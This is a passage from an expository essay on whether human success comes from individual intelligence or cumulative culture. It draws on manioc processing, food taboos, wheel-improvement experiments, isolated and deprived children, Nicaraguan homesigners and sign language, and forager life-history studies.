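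Somebody may have reasoned that washing nardoo flour would remove whatever made people ill. Or some families may have happened to use more water and stayed healthier, and their neighbours copied them. Burke and Wills would have died in either case, so their deaths don't show how the practice began.

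## Whether people understand the techniques they inherit

People who learn to wash poisonous flour do not need to know why washing helps. This lack of understanding, called causal opacity, is a matter of degree and can vary from person to person for the same technique. *Technological Understanding* proposes testing whether someone can predict an artefact's characteristic effects without operating it. A driver might pass this test for the brake pedal but fail it for the gearbox.

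Causal opacity matters because most possible techniques do not work, and finding the few that do takes a long search. If understanding drives improvement, individuals do most of the searching in their heads. They work out how something functions, imagine changes and pass on the reasons along with the technique. But people can also vary what they do, often by accident, and copy whoever does best. The search is then spread across a population, which can arrive at designs that none of its members could explain. The first process would favour individual intelligence as the explanation of human power, and the second would favour cumulative culture.

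### Manioc

Bitter manioc, a South American root crop, contains cyanide. In *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich describes how Tukanoan people in the Colombian Amazon make it safe. They scrape and grate the roots, wash the pulp to separate it into starch, fibre and liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Henrich points out that boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate stomach trouble. But the remaining cyanide causes harm over years, and Richerson and Boyd note that dangerous amounts can be too small to taste. A cook who reasoned sensibly from the evidence of one kitchen would therefore drop the extra steps to save hours of work, unaware that the food was slowly poisoning the family.

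This is a good argument that people can keep up a technique without understanding it, but a weaker explanation of how the technique arose. If the harm is slow and hard to see, neighbours will also struggle to tell whose recipe is better, so copying successful people should work badly too. Henrich adds that the Portuguese took manioc to Africa without the Amazonian methods, and that chronic cyanide poisoning remains a problem there centuries later. Neither individual reasoning nor selective copying has solved it in those places.

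Not understanding a technique also becomes a problem when circumstances change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* points out that people who lose their usual materials, or need an old tool for a new task, will often have to know why the technique worked to adapt it.

### Fijian food taboos

Many sea creatures that Fijians eat contain toxins that are especially dangerous in pregnancy. Joseph and Natalie Henrich found that local taboos forbid pregnant and breastfeeding women from eating the most toxic species. According to Boyd and colleagues, women in these communities share the taboos but give quite different explanations for them, and they tell one another little beyond the rules. They learn the rules selectively from prestigious women. The taboos do not simply follow the food aversions that come with pregnancy sickness.

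If the women had inherited an understanding of fish poisoning, their explanations should agree. Their disagreement suggests that they inherited the rule and supplied reasons afterwards. Still, the first woman to avoid a fish may have done so because she saw others fall ill after eating it. That would be simple causal reasoning, which later generations could easily have forgotten.

Other taboos show how hard it is to generalise from Fiji. Pregnant Sikuani women in Colombia avoid large, carnivorous and sharp-toothed fish for fear of protective water spirits. *Fish consumption during menarche, menstruation, pregnancy and postpartum in Sikuani women from Meta, Colombia* suggests that the taboo may be related to the pesticides and heavy metals that build up in such fish. But pesticides are recent, so if the taboo is old, protection against them is a coincidence. In South Africa's Eastern Cape,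 pregnant women avoid foods including fish, potatoes and peaches. *Food Taboos and Cultural Beliefs Influence Food Choice and Dietary Preferences among Pregnant Women* reports no established link between these foods and the harms that women fear, though some women believed they had suffered the consequences of breaking the taboos. People who follow a taboo without understanding it cannot easily tell whether it protects them, and a few well-chosen examples do not show how many taboos protect people.

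### The cognitive niche

Pinker lists soaking, fermenting, peeling and crushing food to remove toxins among the achievements of human reasoning, while Henrich draws the opposite conclusion from the same kind of practice. In the "cognitive niche", the idea Pinker takes from Tooby and DeVore, people reason out such methods within their own lifetimes. Pinker mentions that prehistoric people probably caused extinctions of large animals whenever they first entered an ecosystem. One would expect this if hunters could devise new methods faster than prey could evolve defences. But hunters who arrived with inherited weapons and methods might have done the same damage.

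Boyd and colleagues replied to Pinker in 2011. They agree that people reason, but they think his idea of the cognitive niche misdescribes what people pass on. If Pinker is right, some individuals figure out why a technique works and then share that understanding. Boyd and colleagues expect people to copy the technique first and alter it occasionally, often without knowing why a feature is there or whether another would be better. In one of their examples, a man sees that his uncle's bow shoots farther than his own. The uncle's bow is thicker, tapers less and has a different plait holding the sinew. The man copies all three features, although only the plait matters. If enough people do this, the better plait spreads because bows that have it shoot farther, and the irrelevant features only add noise. Without inventing anything, someone may make a better bow than anyone had before by combining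 the best bowyer's design with the best hunter's plait.

As further evidence, Boyd and colleagues cite anthropologists' reports that adults in many societies discourage children's questions and rarely give causal explanations. In *Oral Storytelling as Evidence of Pedagogy in Forager Societies*, Scalise Sugiyama (2017) thinks such reports rely too much on Western ideas of teaching. Foragers pass on much general knowledge through stories, and hunters learn about animal behaviour from accounts of one another's trips. People can reason from this knowledge, but as Scalise Sugiyama acknowledges, stories seldom demonstrate how to do things, so they are weaker evidence that toolmakers know why their tools work.

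### Three experiments with a wheel

Nobody recorded how manioc processing or the bow developed, so in 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi studied a technique that people could improve in the laboratory. They used a wheel with four spokes that rolled down a sloping track one metre long. Each spoke carried a weight that could be set at 12 positions, which allows 20,736 arrangements. Weights close to the hub make the wheel easier to spin, and placing them unevenly can give it a better start.

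The researchers arranged 70 French students in 14 chains of five. Each student made five attempts, and all but the first in each chain saw the previous student's last two wheels and their speeds. The average speed on the final attempt rose from about 124 metres an hour in the first generation to about 146 in the fifth, out of a possible maximum of about 154. Afterwards, the students predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. The first generation got 4.6 right on average and the fifth got 4.5.

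In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, which made no clear difference to the speed of their wheels. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six got one that covered both principles. Students who inherited a theory about one principle understood that principle better but the other one worse, probably because they mostly tried wheels that fitted the theory.

François Osiurak, Emanuelle Reynaud and their colleagues in Lyon noticed a possible flaw in the test, as *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* recounts. For each pair, students could answer "no difference", which was always wrong. Anyone who assumed the three answers would be right about equally often would have lost marks. The team removed this option, wrote two longer tests of 24 questions each and added a control group that never used the wheel. This time, understanding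 rose along with the wheel's speed.

A third team also removed the faulty answer option but got a different result, so that option cannot be the whole explanation. In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) tested 90 people in 18 chains, using the original ten pairs of wheels. The wheels people built became faster, but test scores rose only slightly and were unrelated to wheel speed. Participants' written theories did improve over the first four generations, and people with better theories tended to build faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test measured the wrong skill, because participants had practised building wheels, not comparing them.

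That may be so, but the better theories are not evidence that understanding made the wheels faster. Everyone after the first person in a chain inherited a theory as well as two wheels, so people could have improved their theories by reading earlier ones or by describing fast wheels they had been given. The three experiments support the more modest conclusion that a design can improve a good deal with little gain in understanding, although people often learn something about a device while they improve it.

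### Does copying itself take understanding?

Osiurak and Reynaud argue that the main driver of cumulative technology is technical reasoning, a largely wordless ability to reason about the physical properties of objects and apply what one learns to new situations. If they are right, someone who watches a toolmaker is working out what each action does, so copying and reasoning happen together. *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach how to make tools* reports brain scans that fit this idea. But activity in a brain network does not show how much the learner understood, or whether the learner could have copied without that activity.

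Reasoning helps with simple tools. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, which describes a basket-making experiment, argues that people can often infer from a finished object how someone made it. The earliest human tools were probably simple enough for this. Such inference is much less plausible when an object doesn't show how it was made, so people may have come to depend more on watching and teaching as technology grew more complex.

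People also seem to learn less from others' poor results than they could. Nakawake and Kobayashi (2022), in *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution of technology*, had participants design virtual arrowheads. In the second round, people who could see better designs than their own averaged 822 points out of 1,000, compared with 626 for people working alone. Those who saw only worse designs studied them for just as long but averaged only 638. A bad design can show which directions to avoid, and simple simulated learners benefited from this information in at least some rounds.

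Reasoning can even prevent improvement when a wrong idea is appealing. In *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions and hinders cumulative cultural evolution*, Saral, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked 480 people in 40 chains to feed virtual plants with blue, yellow and red nutrients. The best solution was to give each plant one dose of blue, the cheapest nutrient. When all the plants were grey, scores rose by about 17 points a generation. When the plants were coloured, many people matched the nutrients to them, for example by mixing blue and red for a purple plant. This cost about five times as much as the best solution, and scores did not improve significantly.

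Participants copied high scorers about equally often in both versions, so a failure to copy success does not explain the difference. They tried fewer and more similar solutions in the version with coloured plants. Selective copying needs a variety of attempts to choose from, but people who all find the same wrong idea obvious make similar attempts.

### Guided variation

Boyd and Richerson describe a process between blind copying and full understanding, which they call guided variation. Learners copy a technique, change it using their own experience or reasoning, and pass on the changed version. Their changes only have to be better than random ones, not correct. The students with the wheel did something like this. They could not reliably predict which of two wheels would win, but they concentrated on a promising range of wheels, which probably sped up improvement.

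Guided variation, in which people improve techniques through individual learning, matters most when a good technique is rare. Suppose that one person in a population of 1,000 knows a better way to make rope. Each year, everyone compares their rope with one other person's and switches if the other's is better. In the first year, about one person learns the technique by copying. If everyone who doesn't know it also has a 1 per cent chance each year of working it out alone, about ten more learn it that way. Once 500 people know the technique, copying adds about 250 a year and individual learning only about five. Richerson and Boyd make the general point that selective copying is weak until there are enough examples to copy, so individual learning accounts for most of the early spread.

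The kayak keel of West Greenland came from a mix of reasoning, copying and luck, according to Boyd and colleagues. Inuit hunters could not use guns from kayaks, because the boat veered off course while they took aim. In 1824 a prominent hunter named Jens Reimer tried to steady his kayak by trailing a line behind it, which failed. He then fixed a partly submerged board to the stern, in imitation of a European ship's rudder. The idea was sensible, but the board was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters who copied it were embarrassed by their crude workmanship, so they hid their boards below the waterline and found by accident that they could now shoot from their kayaks. Hunters went on making small improvements for another 50 years.

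Working craftsmen seem to have the partial understanding that guided variation requires. Harris, Boyd and Wood reported in 2021 that Hadza bow makers in Tanzania understood some of the mechanics of their bows but not others. This suggests that people can make a good bow without fully understanding how it works. It doesn't show whether earlier makers deliberately improved the same parts that these makers understood.

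### How much of the search happened inside brains

The best numbers on this question come from a computer game in which Derex and Boyd compared people with simulated learners. Players combined basic materials into tools and used the tools to build totem poles. The simulated learners tried combinations at random.

| Average score | Alone | In groups of six |
|---|---|---|
| Bots | 51 | 99 |
| People | 181 | 1,461 |

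Working in groups nearly doubled the bots' scores but multiplied people's by eight. Reasoning made people playing alone about 3.5 times as successful as lone bots, and people in groups about 15 times as successful as grouped bots. If the separate benefits of reasoning and group work had multiplied, people in groups would have scored about 350. They scored four times that, so most of their success came from combining the two.

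The game probably makes reasoning look more effective than it is. The players were university students who already knew that axes cut down trees, so part of what looked like reasoning was culture they had brought with them. Derex and Boyd expect a smaller gap between people and bots in a more opaque task, such as making a kayak. Even in this game, people needed a lot of luck, since only about 2 per cent of the combinations that lone players tried produced anything.

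The balance also depends on the kind of improvement. *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* argues that refining an existing design requires little insight. For example, the sound holes of the violin and its ancestors changed over several centuries from circles to f-shapes, which made the air in the body resonate twice as efficiently. The pace of change is consistent with makers copying slightly inaccurately and keeping the instruments that sounded better, though some may have experimented on purpose.

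Putting a new natural phenomenon to use differs from refining an existing technique because the first steps often bring no reward. A springy branch doesn't help a hunter until someone combines it with a string and an arrow. The first person to do so probably had to imagine a use for it and keep working without immediate benefit. All three wheel experiments provided the wheel and its weights from the start, so they tested only refinement and reveal little about inventions like the bow.

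Most of the steps that turned a crude bow or recipe into a good one could therefore have happened as techniques passed from person to person, with only a little guidance from individual reasoning. The rarer steps that opened up new kinds of technology probably needed more reasoning. This gives individual intelligence a larger part in premise 2 of the inner-loop account than the examples of manioc and taboos alone suggest. But even an inventor who understood the new step perfectly could have relied on string, blades and glue whose workings nobody in the group could explain.

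## Children who grew up without language or company

Even stranded explorers had learned from other people as children, so supporters of the cultural explanation sometimes point instead to children who grew up with almost no human contact. They argue that because these children have human brains but no culture, and their abilities are poor, most of what ordinary people can do must come from culture.

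This argument works only if isolation takes away culture and leaves the brain as it would otherwise have been. But adults who taught a child nothing usually also failed to feed, hold or protect the child. Some isolated children may have had disabilities from birth, which could be why their families hid or abandoned them. If a child can't speak after such treatment, the cause could be a lack of teaching, damage from neglect or a disability from birth.

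### Victor, Genie and the wolf children

People first saw Victor of Aveyron living wild in southern France in 1798, and caught him in January 1800. The physician Jean Itard spent about five years teaching him. Victor learned to recognise some written words and help with household tasks, but he hardly spoke. A reference article from EBSCO mentions modern speculation that he was an abandoned child and perhaps autistic. Since nobody knows how he developed before he was alone, his case is weak evidence about the effects of isolation.

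Genie (a pseudonym) was 13 when the authorities in Los Angeles found her in 1970. Her father had kept her in a bedroom since she was about 20 months old, often tied to a child's toilet seat, and had beaten her for making noise. After her rescue she learned many words but never mastered ordinary English grammar. Many writers take this as evidence that a first language is much harder to learn after a sensitive period in childhood. But Genie had been deprived of almost everything else besides language, and the researchers who knew her disagreed about whether she had a disability from birth.

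The story of Amala and Kamala is not usable evidence. Joseph Singh, a missionary who ran an orphanage in India, claimed to have taken the two girls from a wolves' den in 1920, and his account is almost the only source. The sociologist William Ogburn and the anthropologist Nirmal Bose looked for witnesses about 30 years later and could not confirm that the girls had lived with wolves.

### Anna, Isabelle and the Czech twins

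Two American girls, born about a month apart in 1932, make a more useful comparison. Davis (1947) calls them Anna and Isabelle in *Final Note on a Case of Extreme Isolation*. Both were born outside marriage, and their families hid them until they were about six.

Anna's mother kept her in an upstairs room from the age of five and a half months, fed her almost nothing but cow's milk and seldom moved her. When the authorities removed her, Anna could not walk, talk or feed herself. Over the next four and a half years she learned to walk, dress, wash her hands and speak in phrases. When she died at ten, she had the abilities of a child of about two and a half.

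Isabelle had spent most of her time in a dark room with her mother, who was deaf and did not speak. The two communicated by gestures. Isabelle scored at the level of a 19-month-old on her first intelligence test, and specialists thought she could not be taught. A team that included a speech specialist then trained her intensively. They needed a week to get her to attempt a sound, but about two months later she was making sentences. Within another 16 months she knew at least 1,500 words. She reached a normal level by the age of eight and a half, and by 14 she had passed the sixth grade at an ordinary school.

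Anna may have had less capacity to begin with. Her mother scored 50 on one IQ test, and Anna's school thought her disability was probably congenital. But as Davis points out, Anna never had the expert attention that Isabelle had. Isabelle had also had her mother's company, which gave her some practice in communicating.

Company may also have helped a pair of identical twins in Czechoslovakia. Koluchova (1972) reports in *Severe Deprivation in Twins* that the boys developed normally in a children's home for their first 11 months. Later their father and stepmother beat them and kept them in an unheated closet and a cellar for five and a half years. When they came into care at seven, they could barely walk, had the mental age of three-year-olds and did not understand what pictures were for. Their IQs were 80 and 72 at eight, and 95 and 93 at 11, after two years with a devoted foster mother.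 Koluchova thought the twins had borne the isolation better than a single child would have.

| Child | Language | Company and care | Food | Surroundings | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victor | None known | None known while he lived wild | Whatever he could find | Woods | Unknown |
| Genie | Very little | Mostly alone | Poor | One bedroom | Beatings |
| Anna | Very little | Barely enough care to keep her alive | Almost only milk | One upstairs room | None reported |
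| Isabelle | Gestures | Her mother's company | Poor, with rickets | One dark room | None reported |
| Czech twins | A little speech, and gestures | Each other, and normal care at first | Too little, with rickets | A closet and a cellar | Beatings |

Isabelle and the twins had company and recovered, while Anna and Genie were mostly alone and did not. Five children are too few to establish a pattern, especially since Genie was much older when she was found and Isabelle had the best teaching. But the recoveries show that a child can score very low at six or seven and still be able to learn quickly. Isabelle covered in two years what usually takes six, which suggests that she had mainly lacked things to learn.

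### Romanian orphanages

The English and Romanian Adoptees study gives better evidence, because it followed many children whose deprivation ended on a known date. It is the first large study to follow such children into adulthood, according to the University of Southampton's *Deprivation in early childhood can affect mental health in adulthood* (2017). Most of the children had entered Romanian institutions in their first weeks of life. They were often malnourished, spent much of their time in cots, and had few toys and little contact with adults. After the communist government fell, British families adopted them at ages up to 43 months. The researchers compared 165 of them with 52 children adopted within Britain before six months of age.

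Most of the Romanian children were far behind when they arrived, but they caught up rapidly until the age of six. Many who had spent more than six months in an institution continued to have trouble paying attention or to be too friendly with strangers. Their cognitive problems gradually faded, and most were within the normal range as adults.

Their brains did not catch up completely. For *Early childhood deprivation is associated with alterations in adult brain structure* (2020), Mackes, Golm and colleagues scanned 67 of the Romanian adoptees and 21 of the British ones when they were in their twenties. The Romanian group's brains were 8.6 per cent smaller on average, a large difference of 1.13 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). Each extra month in an institution went with a brain about 3 cubic centimetres smaller. The scanned Romanian adoptees also scored about 11 IQ points lower than the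 British group.

Height, birth weight and known genetic variants for brain size did not explain the link with time in the institution. Neither did the children's weight at adoption, although Mackes and colleagues had no record of what the children had eaten. *A Prospective Study of the Impact of Severe Childhood Deprivation* also found smaller volumes in many of the white-matter tracts that connect brain regions, but no difference in the tissue's microscopic organisation.

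Adoption gave these children 20 years of language, schooling and family life, yet their brains remained smaller. This is a serious problem for the argument from isolated children, because early deprivation seems to do more than leave a normal brain with less knowledge. Mackes and colleagues can't tell whether the brain missed experiences it needs to grow or whether chronic stress damaged it.

An adoption study also can't rule out that families adopted the healthier children first. *Cognitive Recovery in Socially Deprived Young Children* (Nelson, Zeanah and colleagues, 2007) describes a trial in Bucharest that avoided this problem by assigning children at random. The trial began with 136 children in institutions, whose average age was just under two. Half went to foster families that the researchers had recruited and paid, and half stayed in ordinary care.

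Humphreys, King and colleagues (2022), in *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation*, tested 95 of these people at 18. The average IQ was 73 in the foster care group and 65 in the other group. The estimated benefit of foster care was 9 points, or 0.6 of a standard deviation, and the gains were clearest in verbal comprehension and processing speed. Forty young Romanians who had never lived in an institution averaged 95, but they were not part of the randomised comparison and may have differed in other ways, such as care before birth.

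The trial probably understates the harm that a whole childhood in an institution would do, because all but 13 of the children in the ordinary care group had moved to families by age 18. It is strong evidence that early family care raises IQ, but weaker evidence about why. Better caregiving in early childhood statistically accounted for about half of the benefit, while gains in height, weight or head size did not account for it. But good foster parents talk to children, comfort them and give them things to play with, so the trial cannot easily separate the effects of each. The institutions also had some culture, since the staff spoke Romanian and the children ate cooked food and wore clothes.

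### Apes raised alone

Isolation also harms chimpanzees, which have much less culture to lose than humans do, and this suggests that it does harm in other ways than by removing culture. Richard Davenport, Charles Rogers and their colleagues in the United States raised infant chimpanzees alone in enclosed cribs for about two years. The animals developed habits such as constant rocking, and were later worse than wild-born chimpanzees at using sticks to reach food. They still did worse on learning tests more than a decade after the isolation ended.

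Some of this loss may be cultural, since a young chimpanzee normally watches its mother use tools. But rocking is a sign of disturbed development, not the natural behavior of an untaught chimpanzee. Nobody would judge what a chimpanzee brain can do from such an animal, and an isolated child is an equally poor guide to what a human brain can do.

### Adults without a shared language

Deaf people who grow up in hearing families without access to a sign language are a cleaner test, because they can lack language while still having food, affection and safety. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* notes that deaf children with delayed language usually have no other developmental problems. In Nicaragua, some deaf adults have learned neither Spanish nor a sign language. They communicate with relatives through their own gestures, known as homesign.

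In *Number without a language model* (2011), Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues tested four such adults, aged 20 to 29. All had paid jobs and hearing friends. They did as well as their hearing siblings and friends at rotating shapes in their heads. They recognised banknotes and could generally tell which of two amounts was worth more. None had attended school regularly, so the researchers also tested four hearing Nicaraguans without schooling, along with two deaf users of American Sign Language.

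When the homesigners held up fingers to show how many things were on a card, they were always right for sets of up to three. With larger sets they were exactly right only 44 per cent of the time, even with no time limit, though they were usually close. One showed nine fingers for ten sheep, for example. In other tasks, where they had to match a number of discs or taps, they got 33 per cent of the larger sets right, compared with 91 per cent for the unschooled hearing group and 94 per cent for the signers, who counted.

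The homesigners understood that exact numbers exist. After the experimenter secretly put objects in a box and showed the number on her fingers, they gave the same number back 97 per cent of the time if she only stirred the objects. If she took one out or doubled them, they always changed their answer. But they lacked a counting routine, an ordered list of symbols in which each stands for one more than the last. They had healthy brains, a use for counting and neighbours who counted every day, yet in more than 20 years none of them had worked out a reliable way to count. This is better evidence for the cultural explanation than any of the isolated children provide, because a five-year-old with an ordinary upbringing learns to count easily.

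*Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* reports that deaf children who learn their first language late also have difficulty with very small numbers, which should not require counting. Learning language late may therefore have effects beyond those of lacking number words. People can also sometimes match exact numbers without such words. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* describes Australian Aboriginal children whose languages lack words for large exact numbers, but who did as well as English-speaking children by using spatial strategies. The Pirahã of the Amazon, however, who have no exact number words, had trouble with larger sets and with tasks that relied on memory.

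Evidence about understanding other minds is weaker. Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, let four homesigners discover that a matchbox held a key, and that the largest plate of biscuits held fakes. The homesigners then predicted what a newcomer would choose, for a small cash prize. None predicted that the newcomer would be fooled. But of the eight unschooled Spanish speakers, only four passed the biscuit test and three passed the matchbox test. If each homesigner had the same even chance of passing the biscuit test, all four would fail about one time in 16. The homesigners did as well as the other groups at working out what another person could see.

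### A new language in Nicaragua

One person's homesign is limited, but a group of deaf children can create a language together. Before the 1970s, deaf Nicaraguans rarely met one another. A special school in Managua then expanded, and by 1983 it had 251 deaf pupils, according to *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)*. The school tried to teach them to speak and lip-read Spanish, with little success. The children gestured to one another on the buses and in the school grounds, and their gestures grew into Nicaraguan Sign Language.

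Senghas, Kita and Özyürek (2004) traced part of this growth in *Children creating core properties of language* by asking 30 signers to retell a cartoon. All had begun signing by the age of six, but they had joined the community in different years. When hearing people describe something rolling downhill, they usually make one gesture for both the rolling and the descent. Most languages, including English, use separate words for the two. The table gives the share of descriptions that used separate signs or gestures, one after the other.

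| Group | Rolling and descent shown separately |
|---|---|
| Hearing speakers' gestures | 0% |
| Signers who joined before 1984 | 27% |
| Signers who joined from 1984 to 1993 | 78% |
| Signers who joined after 1993 | 73% |

Separate signs for how something moves and where it goes are more useful because people can recombine them, for instance to describe rolling along or climbing down. *Simultaneous structures in sign languages* reports that homesigners, on their own, can show either part of a movement separately but do not usually string the two together.

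The age at which signers joined also mattered. Signers can show that somebody saw a man and paid the same man by directing "see" and "pay" towards the same spot. Senghas and Coppola (2001), in *Children Creating Language*, compared 24 signers and found that those who joined after 1983 used this device more than the people they had learned from, at 0.88 times per verb against 0.63. The increase came from people who had joined by the age of ten. Those who joined later in childhood or as teenagers used the device no more than earlier arrivals who had joined at the same age. The groups were small, but the result supports a sensitive period for language and isn't confounded by abuse, as Genie's case is.

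Senghas and Coppola suggest that one child may have the ability to create a language but not the time, because the sensitive period ends too soon. Children who arrive later can start from what older ones have made and use their own early years to improve it. This is cumulative culture on a small scale, and it took less than two decades. But the children also split up movements that everyone around them showed whole, so they cannot have copied that pattern from hearing people's gestures. Senghas and colleagues conclude that language gets its structure partly from the way children learn, not only from cultural transmission.

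### An experiment nobody can run

To separate the effects of culture from those of care, researchers would need a group of healthy children whose caregivers fed, comforted and protected them but never spoke, used a tool or showed them how to do anything. The children would grow up together and have children. The experiment would be cruel, and probably impossible, since people can hardly look after a child for years without teaching it something. But it helps to ask what each explanation predicts would happen.

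If the cultural explanation is right, the first generation would invent gestures and a few simple tools but live not much better than apes. Their descendants would slowly do better by keeping and improving what earlier generations had found. If the individual-intelligence explanation is right, the first generation would already be far ahead of apes as adults, having worked out for themselves how to make traps and make food safe. In Pinker's version, the start would be slower because people would not yet have a language to pool their ideas in. If the genetic-change explanation is right, a full language would appear within a few generations and other advances would follow quickly.

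The case of the deaf Nicaraguan children supports the prediction about language, though it can't show when the capacity for language evolved. It is also evidence only about language, because the children lived in houses, rode buses and watched hearing people use tools. Nobody knows what else they would have had to invent if they had grown up without these things.

All three explanations allow the first generation to know far less than people in an ordinary village, so the poor abilities of Anna or Genie don't favour any of them. Children depend on other people for both know-how and the care that a brain needs to develop, and the isolated children lacked both.

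## Why hunting and gathering take decades to master

Children depend on others for food for much longer than young chimpanzees do. A chimpanzee largely feeds itself from about age five. In the few hunter-gatherer societies where anthropologists have measured food production by age, children did not produce as much as they ate until their mid to late teens. According to *Emerging Adulthood, a Pre-adult Life-History Stage*, !Kung women in the Kalahari typically still get food from their families in their mid-twenties, when they have two or more children of their own.

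Biologists call the timing of a species' growth, reproduction and death its life history. *A Theory of Human Life History Evolution* (Kaplan, Hill and colleagues, 2000) compared chimpanzees with people who lived almost entirely on wild food, without guns or modern medicine.

| Average | Hunter-gatherers | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving to 15 | 60% | 35% |
| Further years of life expected at 15 | 39 | 15 |
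| Mother's age at first birth | 20 | 14 |
| Time between births | 41 months | 67 months |

Women also spend more than a third of their adult lives past childbearing age, a stage very few wild chimpanzees reach. Human births are surprisingly close together, given how long each child stays dependent. Mothers can manage this only because other people help feed their children.

### How a long apprenticeship could pay for itself

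Kaplan and colleagues trace this life history to diet. Chimpanzees spend about 95 per cent of their feeding time on food they can simply pick, mostly ripe fruit. Foragers get about 8 per cent of their calories that way, 60 per cent from hunting, and 32 per cent from food they have to extract, such as roots and nuts. Hunted and extracted foods are rich but hard to get. In the theory, young people produce little while they learn to get them, but later produce far more than they eat and feed the next generation.

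The model behind the theory asks how long an animal should develop before it reproduces. Each extra year makes it a more productive adult, but it may die before it has any offspring. Leaving out the energy that the animal spends on staying alive, its fitness is proportional to

e^(−μt) × P(t) / (μ − g)

Here *t* is the time spent developing, *P* is food production at the start of adulthood, μ is the yearly death rate and *g* is the yearly growth in production during adulthood. The first term is the chance of surviving to reproduce, and dividing by μ − *g* adds up production over the adult years. Selection favours delaying adulthood until another year of development would raise *P* by a proportion equal to μ.

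The lowest yearly death rates are about 1 per cent for foragers and 3.5 per cent for chimpanzees. At those rates, another year of development is worthwhile for a forager if it raises adult production by more than 1 per cent, but a chimpanzee would have to gain more than 3.5 per cent. Lower death rates therefore favour longer learning. In the full model, animals can also use energy to lower their death rate, and this is more worthwhile if they will be very productive later, so long childhoods and long lives evolve together.

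According to the energy budget in Kaplan and Robson's *The emergence of humans* (2002), by age 15 foragers have eaten 22 per cent of the food they can expect to eat in their lives but have produced only 4 per cent of what they can expect to produce. The budget assumes that expected lifetime production and consumption are equal, as they roughly must be if a stable population lives on what it produces.

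| Units of food | Foragers | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| Eaten by 15 | 22 | 43 |
| Produced by 15 | 4 | 40 |
| Shortfall by 15 | 18 | 3 |
| Eaten after 15 | 78 | 57 |
| Produced after 15 | 96 | 60 |
| Surplus after 15 | 18 | 3 |

Foragers eat more calories than they produce for about the first 20 years of life. Their surplus peaks at about 1,750 calories a day around age 45, compared with 250 for female chimpanzees. If people died at the rates chimpanzees do, too few would live long enough to make up the early shortfall.

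The budget shows that adults support children through a long childhood. It doesn't show that the children spend that time learning, because "development" in the model includes gaining muscle as well as knowledge.

### Fruit early, game late

If learning sets the pace, people should take longer to master foods that are harder to get. The Ache of Paraguay produce the most fruit per day in their mid to late teens, the most honey and palm starch in their late twenties, and the most meat at about 35. A ten-year-old Ache boy gets about 1 per cent as much meat per hour of hunting as a man in his prime, and a 20-year-old gets 25 per cent. Among the Hiwi, another South American people, women keep getting faster at collecting roots until they are 35 to 45.

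By their late thirties, Ache men have hunted over nearly 12,000 square kilometres of forest. Between 1980 and 1996, researchers weighed their prey, which included at least 78 species of mammal as well as birds, reptiles and fish. The hunters lured some animals by imitating their calls and smoked others out of burrows.

Pretelli, Ringen and Lew-Levy (2022), in *Foraging complexity and the evolution of childhood*, tested the same prediction with data on 714 children and adolescents from 28 societies. On average, five-year-olds brought in about 20 per cent as much as 20-year-olds, and ten-year-olds about half as much. Children reached adult levels for fruit by adolescence, but their returns from tubers and game were still rising at 20. The estimated probability of demanding more skill than fruit was 89 per cent for tubers and 86 per cent for game. But most of the original studies covered only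 one kind of food, so some of the differences between foods may be due to differences between places or methods.

Children can gather a lot of food when it is easy for them to collect. One six-year-old among the Hadza of Tanzania reportedly collected 7,000 calories of figs in a day.

### Hunters at 40 sites

The largest study of hunting found that skill changes less with age than the Ache figures suggest. *The life history of human foraging* (Koster, McElreath and colleagues, 2020) analysed 23,747 records from 1,821 hunters, mostly men, at 40 sites. The average hunter's skill peaked at 33, but was already at 89 per cent of that peak at 18 and stayed above that level until 56.

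Hunting skill peaked at about age 24 among the Matsigenka of Peru and the Wola of Papua New Guinea, at 37 among the Ache, and at 45 among the Valley Bisa of Zambia. Within communities, some hunters had only half the skill of others, and hunters differed more in how fast their skill declined than in how fast they gained it.

Koster and colleagues could not observe skill directly, so they inferred it from catches, allowing for factors such as time spent hunting, dogs and guns. Skill is not proportional to the catch. If the catch rises with the square of skill, for example, a hunter with 89 per cent of maximum skill brings home 79 per cent of the maximum catch. Only 7 per cent of the records came from people under 20, so the early part of the curve depends heavily on the formula that the researchers chose:

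skill at age x = e^(−mx) × (1 − e^(−kx))^b

In this formula, *k* is how fast abilities grow, *m* is how fast they decline, and *b* is how much the growing abilities matter. Skill peaks when gains and losses balance, at age ln(1 + *bk*/*m*)/*k*. If *b* is 1, *k* is 0.1 and *m* is 0.01, the peak comes at 24. If decline is half as fast, it comes at 30, although people learn at the same speed. A peak at 33 therefore doesn't mean that hunting takes 33 years to learn.

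Koster and colleagues call the part of hunting skill that grows "knowledge" for convenience, but it also includes strength and mental ability, which they cannot separate with their data. Earlier studies suggest that strength and ecological knowledge both level off at about the age when hunting skill peaks.

### Practice or strength?

Nicholas Blurton Jones and Frank Marlowe argued in 2002 that size and strength matter more in foraging than years of practice. On their view, children mostly have to wait until they are big enough, and can then learn quickly. The two researchers paid Hadza people to take tests of foraging skills. Pretelli and colleagues report that time at boarding school, where people missed some foraging practice, did not lower collection rates in an experimental task. If foraging took long practice, those people should have done worse.

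Strength limits some kinds of foraging. The Hadza's year-round staple is a tuber that grows deep underground, and Hawkes and Blurton Jones explain that young children are not strong enough to dig it up effectively. Among Martu children in Australia, walking speed is a good predictor of success at hunting lizards.

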